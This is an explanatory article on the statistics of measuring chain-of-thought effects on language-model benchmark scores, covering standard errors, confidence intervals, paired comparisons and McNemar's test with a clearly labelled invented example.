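# Statistical significance of chain-of-thought effects on benchmark scores

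## What is compared, and why a score is noisy

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers that researchers use to measure what a language model can do. The model answers every problem, a program marks the answers, and the score is the model's accuracy, the share of problems it got right. Many benchmarks are divided into named parts called splits, such as the hard problems or one subject, each with its own score. Chain-of-thought prompting means asking the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. To find out whether that helps, evaluators usually run the same benchmark with and without the request and subtract one accuracy from the other.

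The two accuracies nearly always differ. They would even if the request had no effect on how well the model solves problems of that kind, because each accuracy depends partly on luck. Significance testing is a way to judge whether the difference is larger than luck would ordinarily make it.

### The prompts

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They illustrated it with a problem about how many apples a cafeteria has after starting with 23, using 20 to make lunch and buying 6 more. The model wrote 27 when it answered directly. When it wrote out the steps, it subtracted 20 from 23 to get 3, then added 6 to get 9, the correct answer. The two prompts differed only in whether the solved example above the question included the working or just the answer.

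A single problem can't show whether chain of thought helps, because on another problem the model might answer correctly when asked directly and make a mistake when it writes out its working. The comparison therefore needs a whole benchmark.

A *chain-of-thought prompt* makes the model write intermediate reasoning before its answer, either through worked examples or through a sentence such as "Let's think step by step". A *direct-answer prompt* tells the model to give only the answer. A *default prompt* is the question with no instruction for or against reasoning. The *effect* of chain of thought is accuracy with the chain-of-thought prompt minus accuracy with the comparison prompt, in percentage points. A rise from 48% to 58% is an effect of +10 points, even though the number of right answers increases by 21%.

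The choice of comparison matters a good deal. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) ran 29 open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. When the prompt gave no instruction about working, virtually every answer was longer than 16 tokens, or word pieces, which is enough to hold some reasoning. When the prompt asked for the final answer without any working, 43% of answers were still that long, and 63% of those contained a real step toward the solution. Many models therefore reason even when the prompt asks for a direct answer.

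The same team also forced direct answers by writing the opening of the answer themselves and cutting the model off at most 16 tokens later. For Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model they tested, chain of thought raised scores on competition mathematics by 2.7 points compared with requesting a direct answer and by 16.0 points compared with forcing one. Both figures are valid, but they use different baselines, and an effect is hard to interpret without knowing its baseline.

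### Why a few points matter now

Some effects reported in 2022 were so large that few readers would have asked for a significance test. Wei and colleagues, for example, used chain-of-thought prompting to more than double the accuracy of the largest models on GSM8K. Developers have since trained models to reason without being prompted to. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, reasoning is on by default in Claude 5 and later models, and users cannot turn it off in several of them, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject any request that sets reasoning effort to "none".

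Chain-of-thought prompts add less to models that reason anyway. Lennart Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School reported in 2025 that the benefit was negligible for dedicated reasoning models. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), which tested three models on five benchmarks, also includes small leads for chain of thought, of 2.4 to 4.6 points. None of these individually passed the paper's significance threshold, which was stricter than usual because the paper ran many tests at once. Effects of this size are the ones still in dispute, and luck alone can produce them on a benchmark of a few hundred problems.

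### Where the luck comes in

Some of the noise comes from the choice of problems. A benchmark of 150 algebra problems could have used a different 150, just as good, and the model would have got a somewhat different share of them right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this precise by supposing that the problems are random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of problems. The quantity of interest is the model's accuracy over that whole population, which nobody can measure, so the benchmark score serves as an estimate. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper for general readers, describes the aim as measuring the underlying skill independent of the "luck of the draw".

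The population is hypothetical, because benchmark authors don't draw problems at random. They write them, collect them from exams and discard the ones they dislike. But people quote benchmark scores to say something about problems outside the benchmark, which already assumes that the problems inside it represent others. Miller's supposition lets us estimate the uncertainty in generalizing from a score to those other problems.

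*Question-sampling noise* is the variation in a score that comes from which problems a benchmark happens to include. It exists even for a model that always gives the same answer to a given problem. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with two models that never change their answers. Out of 100 true-or-false questions, model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. If A would get half of all the questions in the population right, its count will typically vary by about 5 from one set of 100 to the next. B's lead of 2 is well within that variation, so it is not reliable evidence that B is better.

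Most models can answer the same problem correctly once and incorrectly the next time, because they normally generate text by drawing each token at random from a list of likely ones. *Answer-sampling noise* is the variation this causes. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, also lists hardware and randomness in the test environment as causes of variation, and criticizes evaluators for often treating models as deterministic. If a model solves a problem 70% of the time, a single run records either a full success or a full failure.

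### When only these problems matter

Sometimes the wider population of questions is irrelevant. Wang gives the examples of a driving-theory test whose questions are public and a specific set of open problems that somebody wants solved. Someone who wants to know whether a model can pass that test is not asking about its performance on other questions. The calculation then omits question-sampling noise and includes only answer-sampling noise.

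*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls the two targets *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of problems, and *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all potential problems similar to those in the set. The same model run can estimate either one, but the uncertainty is larger for generalized accuracy because it also has to cover the selection of the problems. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's announcement, *New Report*, points out.

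So an evaluator has to decide what the claim is about before computing anything. The smaller error bar is enough for "This prompt raised the score on these 150 problems," but "Chain of thought helps this model with algebra" needs the larger one because it is a claim about algebra problems in general. Most published claims about chain of thought are general in this way.

### The vocabulary, in coin tosses

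A fair coin's true share of heads is 50%, but 100 tosses give exactly 50 heads only about 8% of the time. Over many sets of 100 tosses, the observed share typically differs from 50% by 5 percentage points. This typical distance is the *standard error*. It shrinks slowly as the number of tosses grows, from about 7 points for 50 tosses to 5 for 100 and half a point for 10,000.

A benchmark score varies much like the share of heads in a series of coin tosses, with a right answer counting as heads. Because problems differ in difficulty, each one is like a coin with its own bias, drawn from a large bag and tossed once. The score could have been different if the evaluator had drawn other coins (question-sampling noise) or tossed the same coins again (answer-sampling noise). For someone who cares only about these exact problems, the coins are fixed and only the tosses vary.

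Suppose a coin that may be biased gives 60 heads in 100 tosses. That is 10 points above even, and since the standard error is 5 points, it is 2 standard errors, or 2 *sigma*. Sigma, also called the z-score, is the effect divided by its standard error. It is more informative than the raw effect because a 10-point difference is remarkable in 10,000 tosses but not in 20.

To judge the 60 heads, a statistician starts by assuming a *null hypothesis*, in this case that the coin is fair. A fair coin gives a result at least this lopsided (60 heads or more, or 40 or fewer) in about 5.7% of sets, so the *p-value* is 0.057. For prompts, the null hypothesis is that the prompt makes no difference, and the p-value is the probability of an effect at least as extreme as the observed one if that were true. Many fields call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less, a cut-off close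 to 2 sigma.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists the ways people often misread p-values. The most common mistake is to take 0.057 as the probability that the coin is fair. The calculation assumes a fair coin, so it can't give the probability that the coin is fair. A coin from a bank and a coin from a magician would have the same p-value after 60 heads, even though the magician's coin is more likely to be biased.

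A second misreading is to take a large p-value as proof of no effect. The p-value for 52 heads is about 0.76, yet a coin that lands heads 55% of the time gives 52 heads or fewer in roughly three sets out of ten. Greenland and colleagues also stress that a p-value depends on every assumption behind it, including honest reporting. Somebody who tests ten fair coins, with one set of tosses each, and reports only the most lopsided result has about a 44% chance of getting a p-value of 0.057 or lower. The same problem arises when somebody tries ten prompts and reports only the best.

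A *confidence interval* gives a range of values instead of a verdict. For 60 heads in 100 tosses, the 95% interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%, which is the observed share plus or minus about two standard errors. The interval contains the values that fit the data reasonably well, meaning that a test of any one of them would give a p-value above 0.05. The 95% describes how often the method should produce an interval that contains the true value. If a thousand people each tossed such a coin 100 times and built an interval this way, about 950 of the intervals should contain the coin's true share of heads. The share that actually do is the method's *coverage*. Any single interval either contains the true value or misses it, and the person who built it cannot tell which.

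Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) made 50 versions of the same 100 grade-school problems by changing the numbers and other details, and found it noteworthy that accuracy varied between versions. For one model, Llama3-8B-instruct, accuracy ranged from about 69% to about 81%. ICLR's *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, another conference post, treats each answer as the toss of a biased coin and estimates how much variation to expect. The model had scored 74% on the original 100 problems, and by the post's method that score has a 95% interval of about 65% to 82%. The whole observed range falls within that interval, so chance alone could explain the variation, without any appeal to how the model reasons.

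### An example to work with

In an example with invented numbers, a model answers each problem in a 150-problem benchmark twice, once with a direct-answer prompt and once with a chain-of-thought prompt. The benchmark has three splits of 50 problems (easy, medium and hard).

| Split | Problems | Right, direct-answer prompt | Right, chain-of-thought prompt | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
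| Easy | 50 | 36 (72%) | 41 (82%) | +10 points |
| Medium | 50 | 24 (48%) | 31 (62%) | +14 points |
| Hard | 50 | 12 (24%) | 15 (30%) | +6 points |
| All | 150 | 72 (48%) | 87 (58%) | +10 points |

Scores rose on all three splits, but this is only weak evidence that chain of thought helps the model. If the prompt made no difference, each split would be as likely to rise as to fall, so all three would rise one time in eight (leaving ties aside). The effect on the medium split is more than twice the effect on the hard split, but this is a gain of 7 problems against a gain of 3, which is too small a difference to show that reasoning helps most on problems of medium difficulty.

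Each effect here is uncertain because it is the difference between two scores on 50 problems, and the share of heads in 50 coin tosses typically misses the true share by 7 points. But both prompts were tested on the same problems, so an unusually easy set of 50 would have raised both scores, and some of that luck would have cancelled in the subtraction. We can't work out how much from the totals, because 15 more right answers could mean that the model gained 15 problems and lost none, or that it gained 30 and lost 15.

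## The standard error of a single score

The totals in the invented example are enough to calculate the uncertainty of each score, but not the uncertainty of the effect. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the model got 87 of the 150 problems right, or 58%. The calculation needs only the score and the number of problems, and it starts with a single answer.

### Deriving the formula

Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, and let p be the model's true accuracy over the whole population of problems. A randomly chosen problem then gives a 1 with probability p and a 0 with probability 1 − p, so the average result is p. A right answer lies 1 − p above that average, and a wrong answer lies p below it. The variance is the average squared distance, with each distance weighted by how often it occurs:

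variance of one answer = p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

The last step factors p(1 − p) out of both terms, leaving (1 − p) + p, which equals 1. The variance is largest, at 0.25, for a model that gets half its answers right. It is zero for a model that is always right or always wrong.

Variances of independent quantities add, so the number of right answers among n problems has variance np(1 − p). The score is that number divided by n. Dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root:

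SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Because p is unknown, evaluators substitute the observed score. For a score of 58% on 150 problems, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42/150) = 0.040, or 4.0 percentage points.

That figure includes both question-sampling noise and answer-sampling noise, because the derivation treats drawing a problem and answering it as one random event. It is also accurate only if the answers are independent. If several problems concern the same passage, the model tends to get them right or wrong together, and the real error is larger. For benchmarks that give partial credit, Miller replaces p(1 − p) with the variance of the scores. The technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the right-or-wrong formula even for fractional scores, which, as Miller points out, tends to make the error bars too wide.

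### How fast the error shrinks

| Problems | SE at 50% accuracy | SE at 90% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 11.2 points | 6.7 points |
| 50 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many problems. At 50% accuracy, going from 50 problems to 200 cuts the standard error from 7.1 points to 3.5. For the 58% score, the evaluator would need 600 problems instead of 150 to cut the error from 4 points to 2, and about 2,400 to cut it to 1.

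The same rule applies to the width of confidence intervals. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calculated how many cases a 95% interval of a given width requires. If the true accuracy is 80%, an interval of plus or minus 5 points requires 245 cases, and one of plus or minus 2.5 points requires 983.

Applied to the running example, the formula gives the errors below. They stand in parentheses after each score, close to the layout Miller recommends.

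| Split | Problems | Direct-answer prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 50 | 72% (6.3) | 82% (5.4) |
| Medium | 50 | 48% (7.1) | 62% (6.9) |
| Hard | 50 | 24% (6.0) | 30% (6.5) |
| All | 150 | 48% (4.1) | 58% (4.0) |

The bottom row treats the 150 problems as one random sample. On the hard split, the standard error of the chain-of-thought score alone is larger than the 6-point effect.

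### From a standard error to a range

Evaluators usually turn a standard error into a confidence interval using the *central limit theorem*, by which the average of many independent quantities approximately follows a normal distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual quantities. About 68% of a normal distribution lies within one standard error of its center, 95% within 1.96 and 99.73% within 3. So the score plus or minus 1.96 SE is an approximate 95% confidence interval, and the score plus or minus 3 SE is a three-sigma range, which should miss the true accuracy in 0.27% of repetitions.

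For the 58% score, the 95% interval runs from 50.1% to 65.9% and the three-sigma range from 45.9% to 70.1%. This kind of interval is the Wald interval, the one in most textbooks. We call it "the ordinary interval" here.

### Where the formula fails

The ordinary interval fails when a model scores 0% or 100%. Either p or 1 − p is then zero in the formula, so the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. Taken literally, 50 right answers out of 50 would prove that the model never makes a mistake.

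Suppose the model's true accuracy is 95% and the benchmark has 50 problems. The probability of a perfect score is 0.95^50, or about 7.7%. After a perfect score, the three-sigma range runs from 100% to 100% and excludes the true value. The range therefore misses the true value at least 7.7% of the time, more than 28 times the nominal rate of 0.27%.

Scores just short of perfect cause a different problem, because the three-sigma range can extend past 100%. For 48 right out of 50, it runs from 87.7% to 104.3%. With 50 problems, the top of the range first passes 100% at 43 right, only two more than the model got on the easy split in the example.

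A range can pass 100% because it is symmetrical, while errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. With a true accuracy of 95% and 50 problems, the true standard error is 3.1 points. The score can't exceed 100%, so it can be at most 5 points, or 1.6 standard errors, too high. But it is three or more standard errors too low about 0.32% of the time, more than twice as often as it would be if the errors followed a bell curve.

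### Three better intervals

Several replacements give sensible results even for a perfect score. In the formulas below, x is the number of right answers, s = x/n is the score, and z is the number of sigmas. α is the share of misses the evaluator will accept. At three sigma, α is 0.27%, so each end of the range gets α/2, or 0.135%.

**The Wilson interval.** Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, published the idea in a paper of four pages. The ordinary interval computes the standard error from the observed score. Wilson's method instead tries out every possible true accuracy p, computes the standard error that p would imply, and keeps p if the observed score is within z of those standard errors. The condition is (s − p)² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/n, and solving this quadratic for p gives

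[s + z²/(2n) ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For a perfect score, the range runs from n/(n + z²) to 100%. With 50 problems and three sigma, the lower end is 50/59, or 84.7%.

**The Clopper–Pearson interval.** This method, from 1934, drops the bell curve and uses exact binomial probabilities. The lower end is the accuracy at which x or more right answers would have probability α/2, and the upper end is the accuracy at which x or fewer would have probability α/2. Software finds both from the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1:

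lower end = the α/2 quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)

upper end = the 1 − α/2 quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

A quantile here is the point with the stated share of the curve below it. When every answer is right, the upper end of the interval is 100%. For 50 problems, the lower end is the solution to p⁵⁰ = 0.00135, which is 87.6%.

**The Beta posterior.** A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each accuracy was before the test, and updates it with the results. If every accuracy from 0% to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, the updated distribution, or *posterior*, is

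Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x)

and the interval runs from its α/2 quantile to its 1 − α/2 quantile. For 50 out of 50, the posterior probability that the true accuracy is below some value q is q⁵¹, so the range goes from 87.8% to 99.997%. Its mean is 51/52, or 98.1%. This is Laplace's rule of succession, which Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, states as follows: after m successes in a row, the probability of another is (m + 1)/(m + 2). Statisticians call such a range a *credible interval*. Unlike a confidence interval, it does contain the true value with the stated probability, provided one accepts the prior.

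The last column of this table gives the exact share of 50-problem benchmarks on which each method would miss the earlier model's true accuracy of 95%.

| Method, at three sigma | Range for 50 out of 50 | Misses a true accuracy of 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score ± 3 SE | 100% to 100% | 7.7% |
| Wilson | 84.7% to 100% | 0.32% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 87.6% to 100% | 0.08% |
| Beta posterior | 87.8% to 99.997% | 0.32% |

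Whatever the true accuracy, the Clopper–Pearson interval misses it no more often than the stated error rate. But it is usually wider than the alternatives, and *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calls it "wastefully conservative". For a perfect score at three sigma, the Wilson interval is the widest because it still uses the bell curve. Its lower limit for 50 out of 50 is 84.7%, which is lower than necessary, since a model with that true accuracy would get a perfect score only 0.025% of the time.

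### How often the ordinary interval misses

Brown and colleagues calculated the exact coverage of the ordinary interval and found that it varies erratically even in the middle of the scale, far from perfect scores. With a true value of 50%, a nominal 95% interval has 95.1% coverage for 17 trials but only 91.9% for 40.

The jumps arise because a score can take only certain values. With 40 problems, a model that gets 14 right has a 95% interval of 20.2% to 49.8%, which just excludes 50%. A model that gets 15 right has an interval that comfortably includes it. If the true value is 50%, scores of exactly 14 or 26 turn up about 4% of the time, and intervals a fraction of a point wider would include the true value in all of those cases. Small changes in n or p therefore change whether the intervals for such scores include the true value. At n = 100, coverage is 95.2% if the true value is 10.6%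 and 91.1% if it is 10.7%.

This also undermines the usual advice on when the ordinary interval is safe. Brown and colleagues collected the conditions given in 11 popular textbooks, such as requiring np(1 − p) to be at least 5 or 10. Forty trials with a true value of 50% meet that condition, but coverage is only 91.9%. The problem is worse at stricter confidence levels. For 99% intervals and samples of 45 or fewer, coverage is below 99% at every possible true value, which is a problem for applying a three-sigma rule to a split of that size.

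Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for the central limit theorem), tested the methods on simulated benchmarks, where the true accuracy is known. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 problems), making 80,000 simulated evaluations in total. They computed intervals for each evaluation at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how many contained the true accuracy.

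The ordinary 95% interval contained the true value less than 95% of the time at every benchmark size, though the shortfall shrank as the benchmarks grew. Even with 100 problems, it contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and the Beta posterior came close to 95% even on the smallest benchmarks.

The *bootstrap*, a popular alternative, did poorly too. It draws a new set of n results at random from the observed ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After many rounds (10,000 in these simulations), the middle 95% of the recalculated scores becomes the interval. If every observed answer is correct, every answer in each new set is correct too, so the interval again has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found this with real results on the 15 problems of AIME II, a 2025 mathematics competition.

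The simulation favored the Beta posterior because it drew accuracies from the same distribution as the posterior's prior. The team therefore reran it with accuracies clustered around the middle, near the top or near the bottom. The Beta intervals were then too wide on small benchmarks, but the excess width shrank quickly as the number of problems grew.

Anglin's simulations avoid the issue by fixing the true value at levels from 50% to 95%, with samples of 10 to 250, and their results are similar. The ordinary interval and the basic bootstrap were the least accurate methods. For high true values and samples below 50, the ordinary interval's coverage was often under 90% and sometimes 60% or lower. Coverage can fall this low because a model with a true accuracy of 95% gets 10 out of 10 about 60% of the time, and the interval then has zero width and misses the true value. Arawjo (2026), in *How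 to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations for evaluations with fewer than 100 items and also warns against bootstrap intervals. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

The better intervals also have weaknesses. Brown and colleagues found that the coverage of a 95% Wilson interval can drop to about 84% when the true value is very close to 0% or 100%. On a 50-problem benchmark, coverage is lowest when the true accuracy is around 99.6%. They still recommend the Wilson interval for samples of 40 or fewer, along with a Bayesian interval that uses a slightly different prior.

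### Does any of this matter on a large benchmark?

Miller recommends the ordinary formula because the central limit theorem applies whenever the scores have finite variance and there are many questions. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. This argument holds for the benchmarks Miller has in mind, such as MATH, which has 5,000 competition problems. For a score of 95% on 5,000 problems, the ordinary 95% interval and the Wilson interval both run from 94.4% to 95.6%, to the nearest tenth of a point.

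Bowyer and colleagues accept that the ordinary method is usually sufficient when its assumptions hold. But they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use, do no worse on large benchmarks and do much better on small ones, so there is little reason to risk using the ordinary method. Nobody can say in general how many problems are "large enough", because that depends on the unknown true accuracy. They also point out that many large benchmarks consist of small sub-tasks, and that newer, more specialized benchmarks often have only tens or hundreds of problems.

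Bowyer and colleagues have the stronger case on the practical question, though the choice of interval often makes no difference. For the 58% score on all 150 problems, the Wilson 95% interval is 50.0% to 65.6%, almost the same as the ordinary one. For the 82% score on the 50 easy problems, the ordinary three-sigma range is 65.7% to 98.3%, while Wilson's is 61.3% to 92.9%. Only the ordinary range includes 95%, so the choice matters to someone asking whether the model's true accuracy could be that high.

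### A precise score is not a significant difference

Each of these ranges describes one score, but readers use them to compare scores, usually by checking whether the error bars on a chart overlap. In the post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo complains that when AI companies draw error bars at all, they usually extend them one standard error in each direction. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of covering the true value, yet people read it as close to certain. If two independent scores have one-standard-error bars of equal length that just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16, which is weak evidence. If the bars are 95% intervals and just touch, the p-value is about 0.006. One-standard-error bars can therefore fail to overlap when the difference is not significant at the 5% level, and 95% intervals can overlap when it is.

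*Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) makes a subtler version of the mistake. They built MLRBench, a benchmark in seven languages whose questions concern facts scattered through long texts, and tried several prompts on Llama 3.1 (2024). They then computed the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), for samples of 10 to 500 questions per language. Accuracy settled down and the standard error became small beyond about 250 questions. Since their main experiments used 500 questions per language, they concluded that their results were statistically significant.

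With 500 questions, the standard error of a score can't exceed 2.2 points, whatever the model or prompt. This calculation involves only one score and no null hypothesis, so it can't show whether two prompts differ. The team's results for long texts (32,000 tokens or more) illustrate this problem. The zero-shot prompt in this table has no worked examples.

| Language | Zero-shot prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt | Effect |
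| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 32.1% | 32.0% | −0.1 points |
| English | 43.4% | 41.8% | −1.6 |
| Vietnamese | 30.2% | 33.1% | +2.9 |
| German | 43.2% | 32.7% | −10.5 |

Having 500 questions does not by itself make an effect significant, because significance also depends on the size of the effect. Each score here is an average over three text lengths, which reduces the noise somewhat. But even if the three lengths were fully independent samples, the standard error of one score would be about 1.3 points, many times the Arabic effect of a tenth of a point and not much less than the English effect. The German effect is nearly five times the standard error of a single 500-question score and may well be real, but testing it requires the standard error of the difference, which depends on how often the model gets the same questions right with both prompts.

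## Comparing two prompts on the same problems

An effect is the difference between two scores, and an error in either score changes it by the same amount. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, even though the scores themselves are subtracted:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Calculating this *unpaired* standard error requires only two published scores and the number of problems they are based on. For the German questions in MLRBench, it is 3.1 points. The 10.5-point drop is therefore 3.4 sigma even before allowing for the averaging over text lengths, so luck is a poor explanation for it. The English drop of 1.6 points is only 0.5 sigma.

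In the running example, the unpaired formula gives 1.2 sigma for the easy split, 1.4 for the medium split and 0.7 for the hard one. For all 150 problems, the standard error is 5.7 points and the 10-point effect is 1.7 sigma.

### The first published effects

The early papers on chain of thought reported no standard errors for their main comparisons, but they listed the size of every benchmark, so a reader can calculate the standard errors. The PaLM 540B rows below, for a Google model with 540 billion parameters, come from Wei and colleagues, whose prompts contained solved examples. The text-davinci-002 rows, for an OpenAI model, come from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which used no examples and added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. All the benchmarks contain mathematical word problems.

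| Model | Benchmark | Problems | Without | With | Effect | SE | Sigma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM 540B | GSM8K | 1,319 | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 points | 1.7 | 22.6 |
| PaLM 540B | SVAMP | 1,000 | 69.4% | 79.0% | +9.6 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| PaLM 540B | AQuA | 254 | 25.2% | 35.8% | +10.6 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| PaLM 540B | ASDiv | 2,096 | 72.1% | 73.9% | +1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | 600 | 17.7% | 78.7% | +61.0 | 2.3 | 26.7 |
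| text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 1,319 | 10.4% | 40.7% | +30.3 | 1.6 | 19.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | SVAMP | 1,000 | 58.8% | 62.1% | +3.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| text-davinci-002 | SingleEq | 508 | 74.6% | 78.0% | +3.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The effects on GSM8K and MultiArith are large enough to be convincing without a significance test. The smaller effects in the same papers are less certain. PaLM gained about as much on AQuA as on SVAMP, but AQuA has a quarter as many problems, so the gain is 2.6 sigma on AQuA and 4.9 on SVAMP.

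Kojima and colleagues reported that their prompt substantially improved scores on SVAMP and described SingleEq as a tie. In the table the two effects are nearly identical, and neither reaches 2 sigma. The team also ran both benchmarks with a different phrase for extracting the final answer, and the effect was then +5.0 points (2.3 sigma) on SVAMP and zero on SingleEq. Those results fit their description better but are still modest evidence for a gain on SVAMP.

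In a checklist at the end of the paper, the team said they left out error bars because the experiments involved no randomness. They had used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. This removes most of the noise from sampling answers but none of the noise from sampling questions, and the standard errors in the table apply to greedy decoding too.

Once chain of thought was established, researchers began comparing versions of it, and the effects were smaller. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) used an automated search to find a longer instruction, which asks the model to work the problem out step by step "to be sure we have the right answer". With text-davinci-002, this instruction raised the MultiArith score from 78.7% to 82.0% and the GSM8K score from 40.7% to 43.0%. These gains are 1.4 and 1.2 sigma by the unpaired formula.

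### Why overlapping error bars are a poor test

Checking whether two error bars overlap compares the effect with the sum of the two standard errors, SE₁ + SE₂, when it should be compared with √(SE₁² + SE₂²). The sum is always larger because it corresponds to both scores being off by a full standard error in opposite directions at once. When the two standard errors are equal, the sum is larger by a factor of √2, or about 1.41.

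Two three-sigma ranges therefore stop overlapping only when the effect reaches about 4.2 sigma. In the running example, the one-standard-error bars (43.9% to 52.1% and 54.0% to 62.0%) have a clear gap between them, while the 95% intervals (40.0% to 56.0% and 50.1% to 65.9%) overlap substantially. A reader judging by overlap would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same data, depending on which bars the chart shows.

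Overlap also ignores a fact that matters more than the factor of √2, which is that both prompts faced the same problems.

### The paired standard error

The unpaired formula assumes that the random variation in the two scores is unrelated, which would be true if each prompt had its own 150 problems. When both prompts are tested on the same problems, some of that variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the covariance measures how much.

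For one problem, let s₁ be 1 if the model is right with the chain-of-thought prompt and 0 if it is wrong, and define s₂ the same way for the direct-answer prompt. Then

Var(s₁ − s₂) = Var(s₁) + Var(s₂) − 2 Cov(s₁, s₂)

For right-or-wrong answers, the covariance is the share of problems that both prompts get right, minus the share expected if the two results were unrelated. Calculating it requires the results problem by problem, so here they are for the invented example:

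| Split | Both right | Only chain of thought right | Only direct answer right | Both wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 33 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Medium | 21 | 10 | 3 | 16 |
| Hard | 9 | 6 | 3 | 32 |
| All | 63 | 24 | 9 | 54 |

If the results were unrelated, both prompts would be right on 58% × 48% = 27.8% of problems, or about 42. They are both right on 63, which is 42%. The covariance is 0.42 − 0.2784 = 0.1416, and the variance of the difference on one problem is

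0.2436 + 0.2496 − 2 × 0.1416 = 0.21

Dividing the variance by 150 and taking the square root gives a paired standard error of 3.7 points, compared with 5.7 without pairing. This makes the 10-point effect 2.7 sigma instead of 1.7. Without pairing, an evaluator would need about 350 problems for each prompt to get a standard error this small.

The two middle columns of the table are enough to get the same answer. The difference s₁ − s₂ is +1 on the b problems that only chain of thought gets right, −1 on the c problems that only the direct answer gets right, and 0 on all the others. Its average is (b − c)/n and its average square is (b + c)/n, so

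paired SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 24, c = 9 and n = 150, this is √31.5/150, again 3.7 points.

Miller gives a version that uses the correlation r between the two sets of results:

paired SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

In the example, the correlation r is 0.57. When the two prompts' scores have about equal standard errors, the paired standard error of the difference is the unpaired one multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance. (Miller's worked example has the variance falling by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his formula gives 1/12.) He calls the improvement "free" because it requires no extra model runs, and asks authors to publish paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations. Few do, so readers usually have to use the unpaired formula.

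### McNemar's test and the sign test

A problem is *discordant* if the model solves it with exactly one of the two prompts. The example has 33 discordant problems. The other 117 can't favor either prompt, because the model did equally well with both.

If the prompt made no difference, each discordant problem would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The difference b − c would then average zero and have a variance of b + c, because each discordant problem contributes +1 or −1 with equal probability. This gives the test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947:

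z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

In the example, z is 15/√33, or 2.6 sigma. This is slightly lower than the paired 2.7 because McNemar's test calculates the noise as if there were no effect, while the paired standard error accounts for the observed effect. Papers often report z², here 6.8, as a chi-squared statistic.

The bell curve only approximates the distribution of whole-number counts. The exact p-value is the probability that 33 fair coins split at least as unevenly as 24 to 9. The probability of 24 or more heads is 0.0068, and doubling it to include 24 or more tails gives a p-value of 0.0135. This calculation is called the *sign test*, or the exact McNemar test. On the bell curve, 0.0135 corresponds to about 2.5 sigma, so McNemar's formula slightly overstated the significance. A common correction subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it, which gives a p-value of 0.015,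 much closer to the exact one.

| Split | Effect | Unpaired sigma | Paired SE | Paired sigma | Exact p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | +10 points | 1.2 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0.23 |
| Medium | +14 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 0.092 |
| Hard | +6 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 0.51 |
| All | +10 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 0.0135 |

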